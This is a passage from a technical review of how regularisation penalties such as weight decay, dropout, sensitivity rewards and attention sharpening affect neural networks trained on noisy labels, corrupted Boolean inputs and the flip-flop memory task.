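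Dropout disables neurons at random, so it favours solutions with redundant neurons. The rule needs at most 48 frequencies, so a layer of 500 neurons can have about ten for each, and losing a few does little harm. Doshi and colleagues argue that memorised answers lack this redundancy. Too much dropout leaves too few working neurons for the network to learn the rule or store all the labels.

Batch normalisation keeps the memorising neurons but reduces their output. It rescales each neuron's activation using the average and spread over a batch of examples, then multiplies it by a learned weight. In a run trained on 65% of the addition table with 20% wrong labels, the mix of high-IPR and low-IPR neurons was much the same with and without batch normalisation, but the learned weights were larger for periodic neurons. Part of the benefit came from training on small batches, which increased inversion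 even without normalisation.

Weight decay was the most dependable of these methods in other networks. In one-layer transformers and networks with three layers of weights, full inversion required weight decay. Dropout mostly produced confusion, and batch normalisation produced only coexistence. When Doshi and colleagues trained the original network with −ln p as the loss instead, full or partial inversion occurred only for a narrow range of λ. They also trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with wrong labels. Weight decay again led to full inversion, while more dropout lowered both training and test accuracy.

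Liu and Lu found that stronger weight decay raised the width a network needed to memorise all the wrong labels. Beyond that width, larger networks did better on the test pairs, even though they had memorised every wrong label. However, a network that uses the same weights for both numbers must give a + b and b + a the same answer, so it cannot memorise different random labels for them.

### Why the penalty removes random errors

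Random errors share no pattern, so the network has to store each one separately. A label drawn from 97 values takes log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits to record, or almost 11,000 bits for 1,650 labels. The rule for modular addition takes the same amount of storage however many examples it covers, a central idea in the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues.

The invented penalty values used earlier for correct labels can illustrate why λ now matters. Memorising an example adds 0.03 to the penalty R, and the rule adds 30 in total. Suppose also that fitting one training example lowers the task loss by g.

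- Storing a wrong label lowers the total loss only if g is more than 0.03λ, so λ must be below about 33g.
- The rule fits all 3,070 correct examples at once, so it lowers the total loss as long as λ is below 3,070g / 30, or about 102g.

When λ is between 33g and 102g, the best network adds correctly, even on examples with wrong labels. Above 102g, the best network has no weights. If all the labels are correct, λ should not affect which circuit is best. Real networks can also store an error weakly, which would explain partial inversion.

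*Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020) proves a lower bound on a network's training errors, which rises as the weights hold less information about the label noise. On MNIST with 80% of the labels wrong, a classifier whose weights hold one bit of this information per example must get at least 40.5% of the training labels wrong on average. A method that blocked this information reached 20% training accuracy, equal to the share of correct labels, and did well on clean images. The bound becomes loose when the label noise is not uniformly random.

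### Errors that follow a rule

Now suppose the errors in a set of ordinary sums come from always dropping the carry. Then 47 + 38 becomes 75, and each digit of the answer is simply

sₖ = (aₖ + bₖ) mod 10.

Adding digits by the school method but without carrying is simpler than correct addition, and gives the same answer whenever a sum has no carry. A network can learn this rule and apply it to new problems, so a penalty on memorisation is poorly suited to removing it.

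In the invented example, suppose the 1,630 wrong labels follow a second rule that also adds 30 to R, counting the mechanism that decides when the rule applies. Fitting them is then worthwhile up to λ = 1,630g / 30, or about 54g, instead of 33g. If the false rule adds only 15, the limit rises to about 109g, which is above the point at which the true rule disappears, so no value of λ removes the false rule and keeps the true one.

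Errors of this kind occur in practice. The carry mistakes that Bie and colleagues counted in commercial language models follow a pattern, so training answers written by such models would not contain purely random errors. Human errors also have structure. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that labels with human errors were harder to train on than labels with synthetic errors at the same rate, because people mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. According to *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), a network may learn such errors as features of the images without memorising them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared random errors with errors that a strong model can imitate perfectly, and concluded that the structure of the errors matters as well as their number.

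The most direct comparison for language models is by Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The main experiments used transformers with 3.5 to 86 million weights, trained from scratch on worked mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained either random errors or one false rule throughout, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov then measured

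share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P over all possible wrong solutions).

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. At 86 million weights, the model scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the false rule, or 49.3% for solutions of equal length. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on this corpus, partly because the measure is biased against them. With random errors, comparing the correct solution with only the wrong one in the training data gives 77.6%, which overstates the advantage because the model spreads its remaining probability over many other wrong solutions.

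The contrast held in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, where the share was 54.5 to 56.8% with random errors and close to 50% with a false rule. In a third condition, one digit of the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, and the share fell to about 43 to 45%. Krestnikov cautions that this lower share could reflect less confidence in the correct answer rather than a preference for the false ones.

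Two results complicate the idea that a simpler false rule is harder to remove. With one false rule that changed only the first multiplication, the correct answer had the larger share, 55.6% at 86 million weights. Making that rule longer by adding up to 64 stored constants did not increase the correct answer's share. Whether the model could predict the error seemed to matter more than the length of the rule. Krestnikov kept weight decay at 0.01, so these experiments do not test whether a stronger penalty would help.

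### Language models that memorise wrong answers

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of small transformers that had memorised random errors. In one task, a model learned to add two four-digit numbers from 40,000 training examples, 5% of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit for almost all the wrongly labelled problems, although it had never been shown the correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to reproduce the wrong labels, and by the end of training it had learned them almost perfectly while still solving new problems.

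The model continued to compute the correct answer for problems whose wrong labels it had memorised. Du and colleagues decoded the activations of each layer as if they were the final output. At layer 2, this gave the correct first digit for about half of these problems and the memorised digit for about 10%. At layer 3, it gave the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%. When they supplied the correct first digit, the model almost always completed the rest of the correct answer.

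The model stored the wrong labels as small exceptions in neurons it already used for addition. One neuron was active for results between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564, and the neuron's activation on this problem fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. Restoring the earlier activations in the upper layers removed much of the memorisation and left accuracy on new problems at 100%.

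A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, the model must first identify the mentor. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the activations, the model became worse at producing even the memorised wrong answers, which do not logically depend on who the mentor is. They warn that attempts to reduce memorisation could therefore damage reasoning. Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, found largely separate neurons for memorisation and generalisation. Du and colleagues varied the model size, error rate and learning rate but did not compare penalties, so it is unclear whether weight decay would remove the memorised answers as cleanly in this task.

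Stopping training early would have worked on the four-digit sums, where the model learned the rule before the errors, but it would not work in every case. Liu and Lu found that networks trained on modular addition fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones from the start. They attribute this to training on the whole data set at every step, which can give each wrong label a stronger influence on the weights.

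The evidence on pretrained language models concerns how much error in their training data they tolerate. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, on worked solutions to mathematics problems, with 25 to 100% of the solutions deliberately flawed. Accuracy fell steadily as the flawed share rose, though moderate shares did little damage. Test accuracy may also miss some of the harm from memorisation. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied fine-tuning without deliberately wrong labels. Models that had memorised too much of their training data kept good test accuracy but did worse on out-of-distribution tests. Long training and high learning rates made this worse.

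## Boolean functions with corrupted inputs: penalties on sensitivity

Unlike random errors in the labels, errors in the inputs can make the best available predictor simpler than the true rule. A penalty on complexity can then do harm.

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Boolean functions, which take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and return a single bit. For each training example, they drew a clean string at random, computed its label and then flipped each bit with probability p. They trained the network on the corrupted string with the clean string's label, and tested whether it learned to answer correctly on clean strings. The networks were transformers with one to six layers, trained from scratch, and their median size in one task was about 32,500 weights.

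### Sensitivity and the simplicity bias of transformers

The measure of simplicity here is sensitivity, the average number of single-bit changes to an input that change the output. For a function f of n bits,

I[f] = Σᵢ Pr( f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ),

where x is a random string and the sum runs over the n positions. Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd, has the highest possible sensitivity, n, because every flip changes the answer. A function that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1. For a majority vote of three bits, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, and two of the three flips change it for each of the other six strings, so the sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5. A function with random answers has a sensitivity of about n/2.

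Transformers tend to compute functions of low sensitivity even before training. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared transformers and LSTMs with random weights. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. The transformers were far more likely to compute functions of very low sensitivity. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a similar bias across several kinds of data in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*.

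Two papers offer theoretical explanations of this bias for long inputs. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), a transformer can fit a sensitive function only in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. The same is true of copying the first bit, even though its average sensitivity is only 1, so average sensitivity does not fully predict what is hard to learn. These results do not rule out learning parity on short strings, which small transformers can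 do.

Low sensitivity helps when inputs are corrupted only after training. Peters and colleagues note that a model that is wrong on a fraction ε of clean inputs is wrong on at most a fraction ε + p·I of corrupted ones, where I is the model's own sensitivity. With ε = 1%, p = 2% and I = 1.5, the limit is 4%. But when the training inputs are corrupted, a bias toward low sensitivity can lead the model to the wrong function.

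### The best predictor for corrupted inputs

Suppose that a network sees a corrupted string z. The best it can do is to consider every clean string that could have produced z, weight each by its probability, and give the more likely answer:

f*(z) = 1 if Pr( f(clean string) = 1 | z ) > 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

Peters and colleagues call the optimal predictor for noisy data f*, which can differ from the true function f. Suppose f takes three bits and is 1 only for 111, and let p = 0.3. When the network receives 111, the probability that the clean string was also 111 is 0.7³ = 0.343. This probability is even lower when the network receives any other string, so the best predictor always answers 0. Its sensitivity is therefore 0, while that of f is 0.75.

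With p = 0.2 the probability is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the true function is the best predictor again. In general, if (1 − p)ⁿ is above one half, the string has probably arrived intact, so the best guess is the true answer for the string received. Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018), in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, give this limit on p as approximately 0.69/n for large n. The exact limit is 12.9% for five bits and 9.4% for seven, which is consistent with Peters and colleagues' observation that f and f* usually coincided below a flip rate of about 10%.

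They add that natural data may contain fewer errors than this. But the limit falls as the number of relevant bits rises, to about 0.7% for a function of 100 bits. Weinberger and Shayevitz also proved that the share of functions that are their own best predictors becomes extremely small as n grows, for flip rates slightly above 1/n and for fixed rates up to about 9.7%, though a structured function can still be an exception.

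The usual effect of the errors is to remove the parts of a function that depend on many bits at once. If the values 1 and 0 are rewritten as +1 and −1, every Boolean function is a weighted sum of products of input bits, and the average answer given z is

Σ_S (1 − 2p)^|S| · c_S · (product of the bits of z in S),

where S runs over all sets of positions, |S| is the number of positions in the set and c_S is its weight in the true function. The best predictor is the sign of this sum. At p = 0.2, the errors multiply each single-bit term by 0.6, each four-bit term by 0.13 and each eight-bit term by 0.017. Flipping one bit changes the sign of every product that contains it, so terms with many bits contribute most to sensitivity, and these terms shrink fastest.

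### Random functions and the exceptions

For a function chosen at random from all functions of n bits, Peters and colleagues derived the expected sensitivity of the best predictor when n is large:

I[f*] ≈ (n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ).

| Flip probability p | Sensitivity of the random true function | Sensitivity of its best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50n | 0.50n |
| 0.1 | 0.50n | 0.43n |
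| 0.2 | 0.50n | 0.34n |
| 0.3 | 0.50n | 0.24n |
| 0.4 | 0.50n | 0.13n |

This holds on average, but exceptions seem rare. Peters and colleagues found none among all the functions of up to four bits, or among several million random functions of five to eight bits. They did find one exception elsewhere, a weighted vote of six bits whose best predictor at p = 0.4 is more sensitive than the vote itself.

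Some functions are their own best predictors at every flip rate below one half. Parity is one, because it consists of a single product, and shrinking a single term does not change its sign. Majority over an odd number of bits is another. Its best predictor must reverse when all the zeros and ones are swapped, because the majority reverses and the errors treat zeros and ones alike. The predictor also cannot switch from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. Majority is the only rule that satisfies both conditions and treats all positions alike.

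With an even number of bits, ties break this symmetry. Peters and colleagues count a tie as 1, so the majority of four bits is 1 for 11 of the 16 strings. With enough noise, the best predictor predicts 1 even more often.

A function can also stop being its own best predictor as noise increases, then become its own best predictor again at higher noise. Weinberger and Shayevitz give a weighted vote of 11 bits that is its own best predictor when p is below about 23% or above about 34%, but not in between.

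### What transformers learned from corrupted inputs

Researchers often use parity and odd majorities to test what networks can learn, and transformers coped well with corrupted inputs on these functions. Peters and colleagues used functions that depend on only a few of the input bits, such as the majority of 5 bits out of 40, and trained each type of network 300 times at each flip rate. With 2,000 corrupted examples, the median transformer came close to the best possible accuracy on odd majorities, and at modest flip rates it did better than the best LSTM. On the parity of 4 bits out of 20, many transformers failed even with clean inputs, but some learned the function from corrupted ones, which the LSTMs almost never did.

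A network can learn a function perfectly and still have low accuracy on corrupted inputs. For the parity of four bits at p = 0.2, a network with 100% accuracy on clean inputs is right on only (1 + 0.6⁴)/2 = 56.5% of corrupted inputs, because any odd number of flips reverses the answer.

Peters and colleagues then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, with flip rates from 0 to 30%. Each function depended on five to seven of ten bits, according to the paper's description of its method. There were 5,000 training examples for only 1,024 possible strings, so the same string often appeared with different labels. The transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on new corrupted inputs and showed little overfitting. On clean inputs, however, they generally failed to learn the true function, and did worse the more its sensitivity exceeded that of the best predictor. They succeeded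 only where the true function and the best predictor had about the same sensitivity and about the same error on corrupted data.

Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, because before adding errors, Peters and colleagues had selected settings with which at least 70% of the models learned the clean version of the task. But the experiment does not show that simplicity bias was the cause. When f* is much simpler than f, it usually also has a clearly lower error on corrupted data, so a network without any bias would tend to learn it too.

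### The trap function

To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues looked for a function whose best predictor is much simpler than the function itself but hardly more accurate. They searched among functions that depend only on how many of the relevant bits are on, and chose one with 8 relevant bits among 14 that outputs 1 when exactly 3 or 4 of the 8 are on. The flip rate was 0.2.

The best predictor follows from the probability that the clean string had 3 or 4 bits on, given the number in the corrupted string.

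| Relevant bits on in the corrupted string | True function | Probability that the clean answer is 1 | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 34.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 51.8% | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 63.8% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 59.4% | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 41.8% | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 24.2% | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 12.1% | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 5.5% | 0 |

The two functions disagree only when two bits are on. In that case six bits are off, and each has a 20% chance of having been on before the errors, so the clean string had 3 or 4 bits on slightly more often than not. At p = 0.1 the probability in that row drops to 39%, and the true function is the best predictor.

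Their sensitivities can be computed by counting the pairs of strings that differ in one bit and have different answers. The true function has 28 × 6 = 168 such pairs between strings with two and three bits on, and 70 × 4 = 280 between strings with four and five. Each pair counts once for each of its two strings, so the average over all 256 strings is 2 × 448 / 256 = 3.5. The best predictor has 8 × 7 = 56 pairs between strings with one and two bits on and the same 280 between four and five, so its sensitivity is 2 × 336 / 256 = 2.625.

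On corrupted data, the true function is wrong 38.00% of the time and the best predictor 37.61%, a difference of about 77 examples in the validation set of 20,000. The gap is much larger on clean data, because a network that has learned the best predictor is wrong on all 28 strings with two bits on, or 10.9% of the 256 possible settings of the relevant bits.

The transformers, trained on 10,000 examples, moved towards the simpler function and did not learn the true one. The LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised their training examples. Peters and colleagues attribute the transformers' failure to simplicity bias. The simpler function also had slightly lower error, which remains a possible, though weaker, explanation. Peters and colleagues had also selected a data set on which a table of the best answers did about as well as the true function.

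### A reward for sensitivity

In this task the wrong function has both the lower task loss and the lower complexity, which is the case where a penalty on complexity must have a negative strength. Peters and colleagues accordingly added an approximation of

−λ · I[f̂]

to the loss, where f̂ is the function that the network currently computes. The minus sign rewards high sensitivity and penalises low sensitivity. The abstract by Peters and colleagues describes the term the other way round, as "penalizing high-sensitivity solutions", but such a penalty would have made the trap more attractive.

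With λ = 1, most of the 19 transformers in this test came much closer to the true function, and some learned it. Only a narrow range of λ worked, and Peters and colleagues warn that finding a good value may not be practical. Validation on corrupted data would not identify one, because the wrong function scores slightly higher on that data than the true function does. Choosing λ would require clean examples or independent knowledge of the true function.

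A simplified calculation suggests why the strength matters. If the task loss were just the error rate, the totals would be 0.3800 − 3.5λ for the true function and 0.3761 − 2.625λ for the simpler one, and the true function would have the lower total once λ exceeded about 0.0044. (The actual experiment used −ln p of the correct answer as its loss, so its λ is on a different scale.)

But other functions have an even lower total. One such function agrees with the true one except when exactly two relevant bits are on, in which case it returns the parity of five irrelevant bits. Its sensitivity is 3.61 and its error on corrupted data is 37.80%, both better than the true function's, so its total is lower at every positive λ. A reward for sensitivity therefore doesn't single out the true function. The reward's success here probably also depended on which functions a transformer can easily learn,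 and a parity of irrelevant bits is hard to learn.

The reward failed on a majority of 4 bits out of 30 with p = 0.32. At that noise level, the best predictor answers 1 whenever at least one of the four bits is on, because even when exactly one is on in the corrupted string, there is a 54% probability that two or more were on in the clean string. This predictor has a sensitivity of 0.5, while the true majority has 1.5. Its error on corrupted data is 29.8%, compared with 32.0% for the true majority, a gap more than five times as large as for the trap function. Peters and colleagues tried many values of λ, and no model came close to the true function. They present the earlier success only as a demonstration under tightly controlled conditions.

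### Correlated and uncorrelated errors

All these experiments flipped each bit independently and at the same rate. Unequal rates should make little difference if the flips stay independent. A product of several bits then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2pᵢ for each bit i in it, where pᵢ is the rate at which that bit flips, so terms with many bits still tend to shrink most.

Correlated flips can reverse the effect. If two bits always flip together, their product never changes, but each bit alone becomes unreliable. Peters and colleagues argue that such correlations can make the best predictor more sensitive than the true function, though they call their argument incomplete.

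Corrupted inputs can change the best output for a given string, as an invented example with the majority of three bits shows. Suppose the string arrives intact 40% of the time, and each of the three possible pairs of bits flips together 20% of the time. Given 111, a network should output 0, because there is a 60% probability that the clean string was 001, 010 or 100. By the same reasoning, it should output 1 for 000. For strings with one or two ones, the majority is still the better guess.

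The best predictor is therefore parity, which here is 1 when the number of ones is even and 0 when it is odd. Its sensitivity is 3 instead of 1.5, so a penalty would have to discourage high sensitivity to favour the true function. Each bit flips 40% of the time in this example, but if the flips were independent at that rate, the best predictor would still be the majority. The sign of the penalty depends on how the errors arose, and mistakes in real text are unlikely to be independent.

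### The noise-stability penalty

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) propose a penalty that pushes towards lower sensitivity. Noise stability measures how well a model's outputs agree when many parts of the input change at once, whereas sensitivity changes one bit at a time. For each training input X, their method makes a corrupted copy Y, in which each token stays the same with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise becomes a random token. It then adds λR to the loss, with

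R = −Σᵢ M(X)ᵢ · M(Y)ᵢ,

where M(X)ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to answer i. With two possible answers, a model that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for both X and Y has R = −0.82. If the probabilities for Y are the other way round, R is −0.18. The penalty therefore favours answers that are confident and do not change under corruption.

Haris and colleagues tested it on addition modulo 113 with a two-layer transformer and 2,000 training examples, using λ = 0.75 and ρ = 0.25. The late jump in validation performance came after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. They call this a 36% acceleration, which is the increase in speed (4,500 / 3,300 = 1.36), but the number of steps fell by only 27%. Each step also needs an extra pass through the model. If that adds a third to the compute per step, 3,300 steps use as much compute as 4,400 ordinary ones, which removes most of the saving.

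It is not obvious why the penalty helps on this task. Changing either number alone always changes the correct answer, so correct modular addition is not stable at all, and at ρ = 0.25 both numbers stay the same in only about 39% of the corrupted copies. Haris and colleagues call the speed-up unexpected and do not settle its cause.

They also trained a four-layer model to predict the next token in Wikipedia text, using only 1,000 training examples and a vocabulary of 500 tokens. It reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. They report this gain as 75%, which is the reduction in steps, so it is not comparable with the 36% for addition.

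Their remaining task was the parity of two or three bits among 10 to 100, where the penalty sped up learning by about 35%. They call the task noisy, but the errors were in the labels rather than the inputs. The parity of the relevant bits therefore remained the best predictor, and there was no simpler function with a lower loss for the penalty to overcome. Parity is also fairly simple in this setting. With 3 relevant bits among 100, it has a sensitivity of 3, while a table of random answers would have a sensitivity of about 50, so penalising sensitivity could well favour parity over memorisation.

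Haris and colleagues did not train on corrupted inputs with clean labels. On the trap function, where the wrong answer is already more stable than the right one, their penalty would probably strengthen the bias that Peters and colleagues had to counteract.

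## Remembering one bit: penalties that sharpen attention

In the flip-flop task, a network has to remember a single bit. The rule is simple and the training data contain no errors, but transformers that pass an ordinary test still make occasional mistakes on unusual sequences. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) introduced the task in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* and tested whether penalties, including one on the network's attention, would remove these mistakes.

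### The task and its rare cases

A flip-flop sequence consists of instructions, each followed by a bit. After w (write), the network must store the bit. After i (ignore), the bit is random and doesn't matter. After r (read), the network must supply the bit it stored last. For example:

w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 i 1 r ?

The second write replaces the 1 with a 0 and the ignore instructions change nothing, so the answer is 0. A network that copied the nearest bit, or the first bit written, would answer 1.

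Each training sequence had 256 instructions, about 80% of them ignore, 10% write and 10% read. The main network was a transformer with six layers and 19 million weights, trained on 160,000 sequences. Liu and colleagues tested it on new sequences of the same kind, on sparse sequences (98% ignore, 1% write) and on dense sequences (10% ignore, 45% write).

Every test sequence could occur in training, but some are extremely rare there. The probability that 100 instructions in a row contain no write is 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 in the training data and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 in the sparse test. Only about 70 of the roughly 4.2 million reads in the training data would follow 100 or more instructions without a write, so a shortcut that works only over short distances barely raises the training loss.

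The trained networks typically made no errors on 26,508 reads from ordinary sequences, but made errors on both sparse and dense ones. The error rate varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights or training examples, and even between steps of the same run. Liu and colleagues call these errors "attention glitches". They count anything below 100% accuracy as a failure, because a longer computation may need this operation many times. An operation that is right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of being right 1,000 times in a row.

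They also tested pretrained language models with up to 20 billion weights on an English version of the task, in which the models had to track whether a light was on. The larger models did better, but accuracy fell as the sequences got longer.

### Why attention misses the last write

Attention is the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier positions to the current one. An attention head gives each position j a score zⱼ, turns the scores into weights

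αⱼ = e^zⱼ / Σₖ e^zₖ,

and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. The weights sum to 1. To solve the flip-flop task, a head should put its weight on the most recent write. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers and one head in each can do this, so the networks they tested were large enough.

However, this kind of attention is "soft", meaning that every position gets some weight. Suppose the last write scores 5 higher than every other position, so that it counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as each of them. Its weight is 94% among 10 positions, 60% among 100 and 23% among 512. The size of the network's weights limits the gap in scores, so in a long enough sequence the last write always gets little of the attention.

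Spreading attention thinly does no harm if the other positions contribute nothing to the average, because a normalisation step can rescale the weakened signal from the stored bit. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) proposes such a step. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) tested a similar one on two retrieval tasks, with training sequences of up to 16 items and test sequences of up to 16,384. Over 100 runs, normalisation consistently improved accuracy on longer sequences, but the internal signals still changed with length. In dense flip-flop sequences, much of the remaining weight falls on older writes, which may hold the wrong bit, and rescaling cannot separate their signal from that of the last write.

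Finding the last write also requires a head to combine content with position. *Contextual Position Encoding* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model to show why this is difficult. Suppose a write gets Δ added to its score, and scores fall by δ for each step back in the sequence. A write i steps back then scores Δ − iδ relative to an irrelevant token at the current position, so it scores lower than that token once i exceeds Δ/δ.

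With Δ = 10 and δ = 0.1, the head can find a write up to 100 steps back. But two writes in neighbouring instructions are two steps apart, so the later one gets only e^0.2 ≈ 1.2 times the weight of the earlier one. Raising δ to 1 increases that ratio to 7.4 and reduces the range to 10 steps. In this model, a small δ causes errors on dense sequences and a large δ causes errors on sparse ones. Real transformers can combine many heads and layers, so their trade-off may be less strict.

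### Penalties on spread-out attention

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the spreading with a penalty that favours sharp attention. One version uses the entropy of the attention weights,

R = −Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ,

averaged over all heads. Two others use the negative of a norm: the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or simply the largest weight. The table gives their values for a head that attends to four positions.

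| Attention weights | Entropy | Negative root of squares | Negative largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

All three penalties are lowest when one position has all the attention weight, whichever position that is. A head that attends only to an incorrect write therefore receives the same penalty as one that attends only to the correct write. Only the task loss distinguishes them, and only on sequences that occur in training.

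### Results for 10,625 models

Because the error rates varied so much, Liu and colleagues trained at least 25 networks for each setting and 500 for the baseline, 10,625 in all. They tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 30 and several schedules for introducing the penalty. They also varied weight decay, dropout, position codes and other standard choices.

Attention sharpening reduced errors by up to an order of magnitude, mainly on sparse sequences. Dropping half of the values in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, reduced errors on sparse sequences by about two orders of magnitude. On dense sequences, replacing learned position codes with fixed ones helped most. Liu and colleagues found it extremely difficult to reduce errors reliably on both kinds of sequence, and even their best combinations of methods left some errors.

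More training on the ordinary distribution also reduced errors on sparse sequences but increased them on dense ones. Larger networks were not consistently better or worse.

Dropout also helps over long distances in much larger models of ordinary text. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained transformers with 400 million weights on passages of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. With weight decay, performance on the longer passages peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps, and the score on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, was 55% higher. That score also fell with further training, to almost half its maximum, but dropout greatly reduced the decline.

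Standard implementations apply dropout before a normalisation step, which makes the average signal weaker during training than in use. Vasylenko and colleagues moved dropout to after this step. They then continued training a model with 3 billion weights on passages of about 4,000 tokens, and it retrieved a planted item without error from texts 64 times as long. They had also restricted part of the model's attention to a window of nearby tokens, so dropout was not the only change. Their results suggest that weight decay, which helped networks learn modular addition, can make a model depend more on the length of its training texts.

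### Sharp attention to the wrong write

Sharpening did change attention as intended. Liu and colleagues inspected networks trained on a simplified version of the task with three symbols: write 0, write 1 and do nothing. In a six-layer network trained with the penalty, one head attended exactly to the most recent write, as an ideal solution would. Without the penalty, the attention patterns were harder to interpret, and the largest weight was sometimes on a wrong position even though the network answered correctly.

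In some one-layer, one-head networks, however, the penalty led the head to concentrate its attention on an early write instead of the latest one. Liu and colleagues suggest that early positions have an advantage because every later position can attend to them, so they occur in more training examples. The problem was more common when half the training symbols were writes than when a tenth were.

A second kind of error appears only in longer sequences. In a one-layer model whose position code grows steadily along the sequence, the score that position i gives to position j includes a term k·i·j, where k depends on the learned weights. Liu and colleagues show that k must be exactly zero for the model to work at every length:

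- Suppose k is positive and the only write is at the start. The last position's score for itself grows with the square of the length, but its score for the write grows only in proportion to the length. In a long enough sequence, it attends to itself.
- Suppose k is negative and there is a second write just before the end. The score for that write falls with the square of the length, so the head eventually prefers the first write.

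A value of k close to zero can work for every sequence in training and still fail on longer ones. Sharper attention does not help, because the wrong position has the highest score. Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a model trained on sequences of 500 symbols. On a sequence of 834 symbols with two writes, its attention was correct at first but later moved to recent positions that contained no write.

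Very sharp attention can also stop a network from learning. Once one position has all the weight, small changes to the scores no longer affect the output, so they produce no gradient. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports this problem in a type of attention that can give positions zero weight. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) proposes a penalty with a target level for small transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. In one version,

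R = | average of (1 − Σⱼ αⱼ²) − η |,

where η is the target and the average runs over positions. The term in brackets is 0.75 for attention spread evenly over four positions and 0 for attention to a single one. A target can prevent excessive sharpening, but it also says nothing about which position is correct.

### Training on rare sequences

Liu and colleagues got much better results by changing the data, training the same 19-million-weight transformer on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense sequences. They detected no errors in 6 of 25 runs, and far fewer than the baseline in the others. Each test contained about 350,000 reads, so a very low error rate could have gone unnoticed.

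Sparse and dense sequences were now common in training, so the tests on them were no longer out-of-distribution for these networks. The result shows that ordinary training can find an almost perfect solution when the hard cases are frequent enough to affect the loss. It does not show how the networks would handle sequences that are rare in the new mixture.

### Recurrent networks

An LSTM did not need such help. Liu and colleagues trained a single-layer LSTM with 133,000 weights on the ordinary sequences for 500 steps, a twentieth of the transformers' training. It made no errors on the sparse or dense tests in all 100 runs.

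An LSTM updates a fixed-size internal state as it reads. For this task, it only has to replace the stored bit at a write and keep it otherwise, so it never has to search back through the sequence. The ordinary training data were therefore enough to learn the general rule, and the transformers' errors came from how they fitted those data.

According to *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024), state space models, a newer type of recurrent network, can also represent the flip-flop at any length. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) tested a different form of recurrence on the same task, using transformers that repeat the same computation over several layers, and found that they did worse than ordinary transformers.

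A recurrent network can still learn a shortcut when the task is harder. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, Zhou (2026) trained very small versions of Mamba-2, a state space model, on sequences of up to 50 tokens. On plain flip-flops of 51 to 100 tokens, the one-layer version got 96.3% of sequences right and the two-layer version 99.1%. Zhou then added an "undo" instruction, which cancels the latest write not yet undone and restores the bit before it. The two-layer version got 98.6% right at the training lengths and 87.4% on longer sequences. Its accuracy fell to 41.1% on sequences with ten undos in a row, even though these were no longer than the training sequences.

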